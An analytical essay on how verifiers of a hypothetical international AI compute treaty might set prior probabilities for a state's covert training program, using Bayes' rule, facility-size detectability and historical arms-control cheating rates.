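# Where Prior Probabilities of a Clandestine AI Training Program Come From

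## Why a clean search leaves so much to the prior

Over the past few years, researchers and campaigners have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computing power a state may use to train an AI model. A state that signed one could still run a covert training program, in which it trains above the limit and hides this from the other parties. A verifier would have to look for such a program and judge whether one exists. The verifier could be an inspectorate, a rival government, or that government's intelligence services. Suppose inspectors have visited the sites they asked to see, analysts have gone through the satellite images and electricity records, and nobody has found a hidden AI data center. How sure should the verifier be that there is none?

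After a search finds nothing, the probability that a clandestine program exists depends on the chance that the search would have missed one and on how likely a program seemed before the search. Most of the technical writing on AI verification is about reducing the first number. Better satellites do not supply the second, which can matter more than the first for a search of realistic quality.

### What the verifier would look for

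Frontier models need thousands of specialized chips running together for months, in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment, so most verification proposals rely on counting chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The verifier first checks that a state used its declared computing as it said it did. The verifier then has to rule out undeclared uses, which means accounting for all activity in known data centers and showing that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The hard part here is the last step, showing that a state has no undeclared compute (AI chips or data centers it has not reported under an agreement), or not enough to matter.

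*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to look for violations. A government can use five of them without the suspected state's permission: satellite and thermal imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three others are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which require access. The remaining two require chips that report their own location or use. The paper also describes ways to evade the five methods that need no permission. A state could put the data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, build it inside a power plant where its electricity use would not stand out, or buy the chips through shell companies.

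The AI Frontiers essay *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic than that list would suggest. It argues that inspectors working alongside laboratory and data center staff could make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide. That seems fair for buildings where inspectors are present, but the argument is much weaker for buildings they don't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalog of 28 verification mechanisms, accordingly treats covert projects as a separate target from declared organizations and declared chips.

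As of early December 2026, no treaty between the United States and China limits AI training, and their recent diplomacy has dealt with other matters. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026). President Trump then said he did not want to work with President Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (*Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, KSL). When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said they had not got into the definition (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, BigGo Finance, 2026). The most concrete result in Shenzhen was an understanding that humans should be involved in major military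 decisions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the next day (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). None of these commitments caps training, so any prior for a covert training program is a conditional probability, the chance that a state would cheat on an agreement whose limits, inspectors and penalties nobody has yet settled.

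If the two countries did sign a treaty, each would probably verify the other's compliance. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, found that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

### The arithmetic of a clean search

A clean search is a search or inspection that finds no sign of a violation. The prior, $p$, is the probability a verifier gives to a covert training program before learning the search result, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. The miss probability, $m$, is the chance that a search comes back clean when a program exists, so a search that detects programs 80% of the time has $m = 0.2$.

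Assume for now that there are no false alarms: where no program exists, the search always comes back clean. A clean result can then arise in two ways. Either a program exists and the search missed it, which has probability $p \cdot m$, or there was nothing to find, which has probability $1 - p$. The posterior is the first as a share of the two together:

$$\text{posterior} = \frac{p \cdot m}{p \cdot m + 1 - p}$$

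This is Bayes' rule for a clean search, which is easier to see with whole numbers. If the prior is 10%, a program exists in 100 of 1,000 situations that look the same to the verifier. The search finds 80 of the programs and misses 20. It also comes back clean in the 900 situations without a program, so there are 920 clean searches in all, and 20 of them (about 2.2%) hide a program. The table repeats the count for a lower and a higher prior, with the same search.

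| Prior | Programs in 1,000 situations | Programs missed | All clean searches | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 992 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 600 | 16.7% |

Three verifiers with different priors and identical evidence put the chance of a clandestine program at roughly one in 500, one in 46 and one in six. The first could reasonably move on to other work. The third has learned a good deal but still faces a risk that few defense ministries would accept.

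The odds form of the rule shows why the search cannot do more. The odds of a program are its probability divided by the probability that there is none, so a prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if a program exists, divided by how probable it is if none exists. For a clean search without false alarms that is $m$ divided by 1, or simply $m$:

$$\text{posterior odds} = m \times \text{prior odds}$$

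With $m = 0.2$, prior odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 45, and even odds become 1 to 5. A clean search multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the rest of the answer comes from the prior.

Dropping the assumption about false alarms changes little. If a search of an innocent state raised a false alarm one time in ten, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22, which is slightly weaker evidence. A wrong value for $m$ causes a much larger error, and verifiers who agree on the prior can still disagree about $m$.

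Perhaps the most practical use of the rule is to work backwards from a target posterior to the search it requires. Suppose a government wants the posterior at 1% or lower before it will relax. If its prior is 10%, it needs a search that detects about 91% of programs. If its prior is 50%, it needs one that detects about 99%. If its prior is already 1%, it needs no search by this standard. For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites roughly 90% as the detection probability that international nuclear safeguards aim for when a significant quantity of material is diverted. A clean search with that detection probability would lower the 10% prior to 1.1% and the 50% prior to 9.1%.

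The formula does not determine the 1%. In the nuclear test-ban negotiations of the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections would make up for that. According to an article in War on the Rocks, both sides' numbers were political judgments about how much leftover uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that followed in 1963 left out underground tests. The article recommends the episode to anyone now designing limits on AI.

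People skip the prior in other fields too, usually because a test result looks like an answer. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written text, discusses a detector that reports "98% AI-generated", which a reader will naturally take as the probability that a machine wrote the essay. According to the paper, even someone who knew exactly how the detector behaves on human and machine text would still need the base rate, meaning how common machine-written essays were in that population. In its example, the detector catches 95 of about 100 machine-written essays, but human-written essays are so much more common that only about 16% of the essays it flags came from a machine. The low base rate there makes an alarming result less alarming, whereas a high prior makes a clean search less reassuring.

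### A prior for which program?

No one can estimate the probability of a covert program without specifying a state, a program size and a period. These choices can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

The state and the period are easy to specify, but people often leave them out. If an estimator thinks each of ten capable states has a 0.5% chance of starting a program in a given year, independently of the others, the prior is 0.5% for one state over one year, about 5% for at least one of the ten over a year, and about 39% for at least one over a decade. Two officials who quote 0.5% and 39% may therefore hold the same opinion.

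*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* builds the period into its measure of risk for the nuclear case. It takes the rate at which states attempt a clandestine program, multiplies it by the chance that detection fails, and adds this up over a planning horizon $T$:

$$R(T) = \int_0^T \lambda(t)\,[1 - \Pr(D_t)]\,dt$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the rate of attempts and $\Pr(D_t)$ the probability of detection at time $t$. The result is the expected number of undetected attempts, which approximates a probability when it is small. It corresponds to $p \cdot m$, the numerator of Bayes' rule, so it describes the risk before the search. A verifier who has a clean result should divide by the probability of getting one. The formula also includes attempts that begin after a search. A clean search in March is evidence about programs that existed in March, but it doesn't clear a state that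 starts building in April.

Size makes the most difference, because it changes the prior and the miss probability together. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, an amount of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which lets analysts add up chips of different kinds. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work out what a facility looks like from outside at several sizes:

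- At 10,000 H100-equivalents it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plant that looks out of place on a building so small. One satellite-image classifier they cite found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts.
- At 1,000 the cooling units are the sort that also sit on hospitals and supermarkets, and the same classifier missed every site it had below 10 megawatts. There were only four of these, so the exact cutoff is soft.
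- At 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-meter container.

These descriptions assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a verifier can fully rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

Two hypotheses about the same large state illustrate this, using made-up numbers. The first is that the state has at least 100 H100-equivalents it never declared. This is quite likely, if only because a university may have forgotten a cluster or a reseller may have kept poor records, so we give it a prior of 60%. A search would almost always miss so little hardware, so we set $m = 0.95$, and a clean result lowers the probability from 60% to 59%. The second hypothesis is that the state has a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, with a prior of 5% and $m = 0.2$. The same clean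 result lowers this probability from 5% to 1%. Anyone who argues that the state "surely has something hidden" may well be right about the first hypothesis, but that gives very little support to the second.

Treating a share of chips as a probability is a similar mistake. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a US-China deal could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is the share of chips left unlocated, not the probability that someone is training on them.

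The size that matters depends in turn on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training, ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, working at a typical 40% of its peak speed, would pass the lowest ceiling in about three days and the highest in about eight years. A prior for "a violation" therefore means something quite different under the lowest ceiling than under the highest.

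A state could also exceed the limit inside a declared data center by misreporting what the chips are doing. A search for hidden buildings has a miss probability $m$ of essentially 1 for that kind of cheating, so the posterior is essentially equal to the prior. A verifier who cares about both hidden and declared sites needs a separate prior and search for each.

### Two places to start

Once the hypothesis is fixed, the estimator still needs a number for $p$. One way to get it is to assess the particular state's motive, capability and opportunity. Motive is whether the state would want a covert training program, given what it might gain and what it would lose if caught. Capability is whether it has the engineers, power and know-how to run one that matters. Opportunity is whether it could gather the undeclared resources, above all the chips. A program needs all three, so strong evidence against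 any one of them lowers the prior, however worrying the others look.

The other way is to start with a set of comparable past agreements, called the reference class, find how often states secretly broke them, and adjust from that base rate. There has never been an agreement limiting AI training, so the reference class has to come from elsewhere. The closest candidates are arms control treaties. States have certainly cheated on these, but how often depends a good deal on which treaties are counted.

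## How often states have cheated on arms control treaties

The base rate of cheating is the number of times states cheated divided by the number of chances they had. To compute it, an analyst has to decide what counts as cheating and whether to count chances in treaties, member states or years of membership. The easiest place to start is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because scholars have coded its record year by year. The treaty opened for signature in 1968. Five members may keep nuclear weapons, while the others promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

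### Nuclear weapons programs inside the NPT

Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* counts 16 states, excluding the five recognized nuclear powers, that have had an active nuclear weapons program since 1968. Nine of them belonged to the NPT at some point while their program was running. Kaplow codes a member as violating the treaty in every year it seeks nuclear weapons and as complying in every other year. Late paperwork and late announcements of new facilities do not count as violations. Most of the program dates come from an earlier dataset by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, to which Kaplow added Libya (1970 to 2003) and Syria (2001 to 2007). Of the nine, only North Korea acquired a bomb, which it tested in 2006 after leaving the treaty in 2003.

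*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) relies on a slightly shorter list of seven members that pursued nuclear weapons: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. The difference seems to be Taiwan and Romania, which both appear in Kaplow's data. Kaplow concedes that reasonable analysts can disagree about which years a program was active, even with decades of hindsight.

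The treaty had 187 members by the end of the period that Kaplow charts. Nine out of 187 is just under 5%, and seven is just under 4%. These are the shares of members that ever tried, over about four decades. A verifier usually cares about a shorter period, so it helps to count in member-years (one state in the treaty for one year). Kaplow's simplest statistical model covers 5,662 member-years up to 2010. Nine programs over those member-years is a rate of 0.16% a year, or one for every 630 member-years. At that rate, an average member has a 1.6% chance of starting a program within a decade, and a treaty with 185 such members would see about three in that time. The true rate of new starts is probably a little lower, because some of the nine programs may have begun before the state joined.

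But a search is meant to find any program that exists today, and most of those will have started in earlier years. The share of members with a program at a given moment is the yearly rate of starts multiplied by the average length of a program. Libya's program lasted about 33 years and Syria's about six. If the average were ten years, 1.6% of members would have a program at any one time, and if it were 20 years, 3.2% would.

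Most of the 187 members had neither the wish nor the means to build a bomb, and including them lowers the rate. If, for illustration, only 50 had the engineers, money and nuclear industry to try, the same nine programs would give a prior of 18% for a capable state, almost four times the rate for all 187.

### The same count for great-power rivals

A treaty between the United States and China would have two very capable members, so its nearest precedents are US agreements with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Baker lists six that limited nuclear delivery systems or missile defenses: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the SALT I interim agreement of 1972, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, START of 1991, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START of 2010.

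Russia's breach of the INF Treaty is the closest parallel to a covert training program. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. According to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a State Department review of 35 years of American compliance reports, Russia began covertly developing a banned cruise missile, probably in the mid-2000s, and started flight tests in 2008. American officials raised the violation with Moscow in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the charge and later deployed several battalions of the missile.

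The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was a different sort of violation, because nobody can hide a building that size from satellites. The ABM Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar there. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) explains that when the two sides signed the treaty, an illegal radar like this seemed very unlikely because the other side would almost certainly see it. The Soviets built it anyway, assuming they could tolerate the American response. Their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit "a clear violation" until about 1990, after which they began to dismantle the radar. A good chance of detection may therefore not be enough to deter a state.

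The Soviet Union is the best-known violator of the multilateral Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It kept an offensive biological weapons program after it signed, and Russia later acknowledged inheriting the program. Japan and Italy had earlier violated the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped heavy cruisers at 10,000 tons. Both built heavier ones while reporting that they had kept to the limit.

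The table turns the Soviet and Russian cases into rates. The six bilateral treaties were in force for a combined 104 years or so, and the biological convention adds another 51. The row with lesser charges includes two more cases. President Reagan accused the Soviets of misusing former missile sites under SALT I. Under New START, Russia refused inspections and stopped sending data after it suspended the treaty in 2023, according to a State Department report described in Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*.

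| What counts as a case | Cases | Share | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT members that sought nuclear weapons | 9 of 187 members | 5% | 0.16% |
| Moscow's hidden weapons, six bilateral treaties | 1 of 6 treaties | 17% | 1.0% |
| The same, plus the biological convention | 2 of 7 treaties | 29% | 1.3% |
| Hidden weapons and the Krasnoyarsk radar, six bilateral treaties | 2 of 6 treaties | 33% | 1.9% |
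| The same, plus lesser charges under SALT I and New START | 4 of 6 treaties | 67% | 3.8% |

The yearly rate is between six and 24 times higher for the bilateral treaties than for the NPT. These figures are reliable only to about an order of magnitude, because there are so few events and all of them come from one capital.

They also depend heavily on American judgments. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the US compliance report leaves out context about how some treaties ended and evidence for some of its claims. It adds that other countries might question the finding that the United States itself fully complies. Russia has made its own accusations under the INF Treaty, although Baker considers some of them tenuous, such as the claim that American drones are cruise missiles. Counting each party separately, the six bilateral treaties gave 12 chances to cheat. If the United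 States did keep all six, the two serious violations amount to a rate of 17%, half the rate for Moscow alone. The lower figure is better for an estimator with no particular reason to think that a rival will behave like the Soviet Union.

### What each side calls a violation

People who study this record disagree sharply about whether states keep their arms control promises. Much of the disagreement comes from what they count.

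In *Arms Control*, a commentary published by the Hudson Institute, Schneider describes decades of "serial" violations by Moscow. According to Schneider, Moscow began violating the ABM Treaty on a massive scale almost as soon as it had signed, and also broke the Biological Weapons Convention and later the INF Treaty, while administrations of both American parties looked away. Schneider thinks cheating suited Russia better than withdrawing because the United States kept complying. The commentary quotes a 1985 directive in which Reagan wrote that "all deliberate Soviet violations are equally important." Counting violations this way is reasonable if the question is whether a government feels bound by its signature, because a small deliberate breach is as good evidence on that question as a large one.

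Koch and colleagues, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, look back over a century and conclude that arms control agreements are rarely free of violations. Their four cases are Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea. They acknowledge that one could call the sample skewed, since every case involves a violation. The institute has continued the argument in a collection of papers from 2014 to 2026 by one of its authors on Russian noncompliance with the INF Treaty and New START (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

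This way of counting treats a treaty as violated if any party ever breaks it, so a large treaty is almost certain to count as violated even if each member is unlikely to cheat. Suppose each of 185 members has a 5% chance of cheating at some point, independently of the others. The chance that nobody cheats is then $0.95^{185}$, or less than one in 10,000. With only two members, it is about 90%. Nearly every large treaty can therefore have had a violator even if 95% of members have complied.

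The number of violations counted can vary widely even for one country in one year. In June, The Washington Times (2020) reported nine major compliance failures by Russia, with New START as the only positive finding. The Heritage Foundation's *Can Russia Be Trusted on International Security Pacts?*, written before New START was renewed, cites violations of at least four agreements. The American envoy who presented the longer list said it included invasions and assassination attempts. Ford describes several other complaints behind it, including troops stationed in neighboring countries without their consent and illegal limits on observation flights. Russia committed many of these breaches openly, so they have little bearing on how often states hide a program.

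In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the physicist Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at the end of the Cold War, counts only violations that matter militarily. He reviews six violations of the INF Treaty that the US government had listed by 1993. In one, the Soviets moved missiles on their launchers when the two should have traveled separately. In another, inspectors found two missiles at a base from which the Soviets should have removed them. Hafemeister attributes most of the violations to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and weighs them against the 1,846 missiles that the Soviets destroyed under the treaty. He calls the Krasnoyarsk radar a clear-cut violation without military significance. His assessment of the INF Treaty covers only its early years, though, and would be hard to extend to the cruise missile that Russia developed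 later.

Kaplow also reports high compliance, with at most a handful of NPT members in violation at any one time. That conclusion depends on defining violation narrowly and on comparing the number of violators with the treaty's very large membership.

Baker looks at something else, namely whether verification systems have missed serious violations. The review picks out the strongest widely used system for each of three kinds of treaty:

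- For the NPT, this is IAEA inspection under an Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit more places.
- For the bilateral treaties, it is the combination of on-site inspections and satellites under the INF Treaty, START and New START.
- For nuclear test bans, it is a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations.

Baker finds no known major failure in any of the three. Weaker systems have failed. The IAEA did not notice secret facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built while they had no Additional Protocol in force.

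Baker's finding is mainly evidence about the miss probability $m$, whereas the other authors are arguing about the prior $p$. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there have been very few attempts to cheat under the strongest verification systems. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons program with an Additional Protocol in force. The INF Treaty's inspections ran for 13 years from 1988 and ended before Russia is thought to have started work on the banned missile. American intelligence found the missile without inspections. Baker tentatively calls this intelligence monitoring adequate, partly because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the first accusation.

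Baker and Ford disagree even about test bans. Baker sees no clear violation of any of these treaties. Ford writes that the American compliance report for 1990 found the Soviet Union in breach of the 1963 ban because radioactive material from its tests had escaped into the atmosphere.

The cases relevant to estimating the prior for a covert training program are those in which the cheating was deliberate, hidden and large enough to matter. The nine NPT programs, the Soviet biological program and the INF missile meet that standard reasonably well, while Krasnoyarsk meets only part of it.

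### Cheating that nobody found

All of these counts leave out programs that stayed secret. The correction looks simple. If a share $d$ of all programs eventually comes to light, the number on record is $d$ times the true number, so

$$\text{true number} = \frac{\text{number on record}}{d}$$

If $d = 0.9$, the nine programs Kaplow counts imply a total of ten. If $d = 0.5$, the total is 18, or about 10% of NPT members, and if $d = 0.25$, it is 36, or about 19%.

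Nobody can measure $d$, because that would require a list of all programs, including those no one has found. Baker offers two reasons to think that few successful nuclear programs remain hidden. States that want a bomb for deterrence or prestige have to tell someone about it, and changes of leadership or incentives often reveal old secrets, as happened to varying degrees in South Africa, Brazil and Libya. Both reasons are fairly persuasive for programs that succeeded or grew large, but less so for a small effort that a government dropped after two years. The first reason may not apply to AI at all, since a state could use a secretly trained model without announcing it.

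The Soviet biological program shows how much $d$ depends on when someone counts violations. Moscow signed the convention in 1972. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 gave outsiders a strong reason for suspicion, and American officials concluded that it came from a biological weapons facility. The US government published a formal finding of violation in 1984. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, blamed the outbreak on germ warfare work. The program stayed hidden for seven, 12 or 20 years, depending on whether one measures to suspicion, accusation or admission. A historian who counted violations of the convention in 1978 would have missed this one. The INF missile took less time. The first American complaint came between five and roughly eight years after development started, and the range mostly reflects uncertainty about the start date.

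The historian's $d$ also differs from a verifier's chance of detection, so a high $d$ doesn't justify a low $m$. Historians have decades to learn about a program from defectors, opened archives and fallen governments, whereas a verifier has to find it while it is running. The Soviet case counts as detected for the historian, but a verifier searching in the mid-1970s would have found no violation.

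Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that discovering a violator can be a sign that the NPT and the IAEA are working, since they exist partly to expose violators. They think critics are wrong to take each new violator as a sign that the treaty is failing. Base rates can mislead for the same reason, because a treaty with less cheating can have more recorded violations if its inspectors catch a larger share of the cheaters. If 10% of members cheat on one treaty and inspectors catch a fifth of them, the record will show violations by 2% of members. If 3% cheat on another and inspectors catch nine-tenths of them, it will show violations by 2.7%.

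The main case is North Korea, where the IAEA caught the government understating one program but missed another. North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors visited six times between May 1992 and February 1993 and took samples from equipment and waste. The mix of isotopes in the samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium three times between 1989 and 1991, and IAEA officials estimated the total at 7 to 14 kilograms. A 1994 deal with the United States then confined the inspectors to the facilities that North Korea had agreed to freeze. During those years North Korea built up a secret uranium enrichment program elsewhere, which the IAEA did not detect and which came to light in 2002. No single detection rate describes both results, because the second program was in places where the inspectors could not go.

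Inspectors also rarely find secret sites unaided. According to Baker, the IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and in three it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. Peh and Park credit the IAEA's own sampling with finding uranium particles in Syria, but Baker points out that Israel had already bombed the site and Western agencies had told the inspectors about it.

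False accusations, by contrast, make the count of violations too high. In the 1980s the US government charged that the Soviets had probably tested nuclear weapons above the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on the issue in 1987, recalls that six agencies split three to three and that Reagan broke the tie in favor of a "likely" violation. The analysts had underestimated the effect of geological differences between the Soviet and American test sites, so they overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 resolved the dispute, and the first President Bush dropped the charge in 1990. Kaplow mentions a better-known false alarm, the American belief before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. A careful estimator would subtract cases like these from the count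 before dividing by $d$.

### Who signs, and why

A treaty can have a good record because it restrains its members, or because the states that would have cheated never joined. Political scientists call the second possibility screening. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply because their treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. Jana von Stein showed in 2005 that states which sign an agreement already differ from those which don't, so anyone who simply compares the two groups will attribute those existing differences to the treaty.

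The nuclear record clearly shows some screening. Seven of Kaplow's 16 weapons programs belonged to states outside the NPT, and Peh and Park treat India and Pakistan's refusal to join as a sign of those states' intentions. But screening does not seem to explain everything. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for it in a 2016 study and still found that NPT membership made a weapons program less likely. In Kaplow's data, members were also less likely to seek weapons when a larger share of the membership had accepted full inspections, which should have made no difference if the treaty constrained no one.

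The relevant rate for an AI treaty is the one among states with a strong reason to cheat, but the NPT average also includes many states that had none. This is a reason to set the prior for a major AI power well above 0.16% a year.

A state's decision to sign a treaty is also evidence about whether it will cheat, though people disagree about whether signing makes cheating more or less likely. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Koch and colleagues quote, thought that rivals reach arms control agreements only when they no longer need them. If Gray was right, the United States and China would sign an AI treaty only after both had lost much of their interest in breaking it, and the prior should be lower than their rivalry suggests. Schneider's account of Russia implies the opposite, since a government might join a treaty, or stay in it, because it expects the other side to comply while it cheats.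 States may also sign under pressure, and Koch and colleagues find that governments are more likely to break agreements that others forced on them, as Germany did after Versailles. An estimator should therefore consider why each government signed.

### A rate that changes

Kaplow finds that states are more likely to cheat after other states have cheated, so the rate of cheating is not constant, as the arithmetic so far has treated it. This happens because a state gives up a weapon on the understanding that others will too, and each violation it learns of makes the bargain look worse.

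To test this, Kaplow measured the trend in NPT violations by taking the number of violators in a given year and subtracting the number three years earlier. With other factors held fixed, an increase of one in this difference is associated with about 1.9 times the odds of a weapons program. The effect is marginal for most members. For the minority at real risk, the probability of seeking weapons is about 25 percentage points higher when the record is slightly worsening than when it is slightly improving. The trend made no significant difference while inspections were weak, presumably because a record without violations means little when nobody is in a position to find them.

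One possible flaw in this test is that a state that starts a program adds one to the trend itself, which could create part of the association automatically. However, the result also holds when Kaplow counts only violations outside a state's own region, which excludes the state's own program. The data also include information that governments did not have at the time, but Kaplow got the same result when assuming that some states were unaware of a program for its first five years.

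The rate also seems to follow relations between the great powers. Ford describes Soviet and Russian behavior as bad in the tense early 1980s, better as the Cold War ended, and worse again from the 2000s. Even then, Russia kept to the limits on long-range nuclear weapons, at least until 2020, when Ford was writing. An average over 50 years hides both patterns. The 1990s were the only decade of the nuclear age in which no new country began a nuclear weapons program, so a base rate taken from those years would have been too low for the years that followed.

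In a treaty with two members, one violation means half the membership has cheated. If Kaplow's mechanism carries over, discovering a covert program in one country should immediately raise the prior for the other. Estimates that treat the two as independent will understate the chance that both are cheating.

### Which record fits an AI treaty

The case for using the NPT is that it poses a similar verification problem, as Baker describes in detail. Nuclear plants and data centers both have legitimate uses and contain secrets, and both depend on a scarce input that inspectors can account for, either uranium or advanced chips. The NPT also offers thousands of member-years of data. However, enriching uranium releases particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and AI training leaves no obvious equivalent. A larger objection is that few of the 187 members were in an arms race when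 they signed, whereas the United States and China would be in one when signing an AI treaty.

The bilateral treaties match the parties much better. Two powers with a lot at stake limited the same weapons and checked on each other. Their record on long-range missiles is encouraging, since Baker finds no case widely regarded as an attempt to keep far more of them than a treaty allowed. But missiles and their launchers are easier to count from a satellite than computing power, and inspectors under these treaties visited only declared sites. Because there were only six treaties, all between the same two countries, discovering one more violation would also change the rate substantially.

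The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. It banned work that can be done in ordinary-looking laboratories, and it had no inspections. Koch and colleagues say it does not lend itself to verification and that someone will inevitably violate it, although they think it is still useful for setting a norm. Of the two superpowers that joined, the Soviet Union ran a large secret program for many years. An AI treaty that relied on declarations, with no right to inspect suspicious buildings, would have a similar weakness.

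It seems sensible to begin with the rate for hidden weapons under the bilateral treaties, about 1% a year, since those treaties had the right kind of parties. An estimator could then lower that rate toward the NPT rate if the new treaty lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice, or raise it if the treaty does not.

Over ten years, the NPT rate gives a prior of about 1.6% for one state, and the bilateral rate for hidden weapons gives about 9%, or about 18% if Krasnoyarsk is counted. If any program begun in those years is still running, and a search that misses 20% of programs finds nothing, the three priors fall to about 0.3%, 2% and 4%. A government that wanted the probability below 1% would have reached that level only if it had started from the NPT rate. To narrow the range further, it would have to look at the particular state, beginning with what that state would gain from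 training in secret.

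## Motive: when a state would want to train in secret

A government that considers a covert training program has to weigh what it would gain if nobody noticed against what it would lose if somebody did. Let $G$ be the gain from undetected cheating and $L$ the loss from detected cheating, both compared with keeping to the agreement. If $d$ is the probability of detection (one minus the miss probability $m$), cheating is worth $(1-d)G - dL$ on average. That is positive when

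$$d < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the value of a secret program to a government ($G$) equals the penalty for being caught ($L$), cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. If $G$ is four times $L$, cheating is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 80%. Nuclear safeguards are designed for about a 90% chance of detection. The same chance of detecting a secret AI program would deter a government only if it valued the program at less than nine times the penalty.

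The condition assumes that a state gains nothing if it gets caught, which is often too optimistic. Russia went on to deploy its banned cruise missile after the United States complained about it. Inspectors who find a hidden data center a month after training ended may be unable to recover the model, because the state could have copied it elsewhere. Suppose the state keeps a share $r$ of the gain even when caught. Cheating then pays when

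$$d < \frac{G}{(1-r)G+L}$$

If $G$ is four times $L$ and $r$ is one quarter, the right-hand side is exactly 1, so a state expects to gain from cheating unless detection is certain. A verifier may therefore deter more cheating by catching programs early than by raising the chance of catching them eventually.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a fuller version. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and a rival can offer it a better settlement of their disputes if it doesn't. In each round the first state can pay a cost $k$ for a chance $\lambda$ of becoming armed. If there are no inspectors, the rival notices a failed attempt with probability $\tau$. A deal can hold without inspectors if

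$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k$$

Here $W$ is what the state can expect once it is armed, $V$ is what it gets if the deal collapses, $S$ is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, and $\delta$ discounts later payoffs. The left side is the reward the state would forfeit, multiplied by the chance of exposure, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

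In this version, much of $L$ is the lost reward for complying, so a state that gets little from a treaty also has little to lose by breaking it. The version also assumes that a successful program reveals itself, which is why $\lambda$ appears on the left. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success and monitoring has a 10% chance of catching it, the chance of exposure is 28%. But a secretly trained model might stay secret, in which case the chance of exposure would be only 10%.

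### Why the prior depends on the inspections

When a search finds nothing, Bayes' rule takes the prior probability of a program and the probability that the search would miss one as separate inputs. But better inspections lower both, because a government that expects good inspections has less reason to start a program.

An estimator cannot observe $G$ or $L$ and has to assign probabilities to their possible values. The table shows an example for one state, using made-up numbers.

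| Gain from undetected cheating | Estimator's probability | Cheating pays if detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the loss | 50% | 20% |
| Equal to the loss | 30% | 50% |
| Four times the loss | 15% | 80% |
| 19 times the loss | 5% | 95% |

If the state expects a 30% chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile in every row except the first, and the probability of a motive is 50%. If it expects a 90% chance, cheating is worthwhile only in the last row, and the probability is 5%. We assume for simplicity that a state with a motive always starts a program. If inspectors who detect 90% of programs then search and find nothing, a prior of 5% falls to a posterior of about 0.5%. Someone who estimated 50% when inspections were weak and never revised it would get about 9%.

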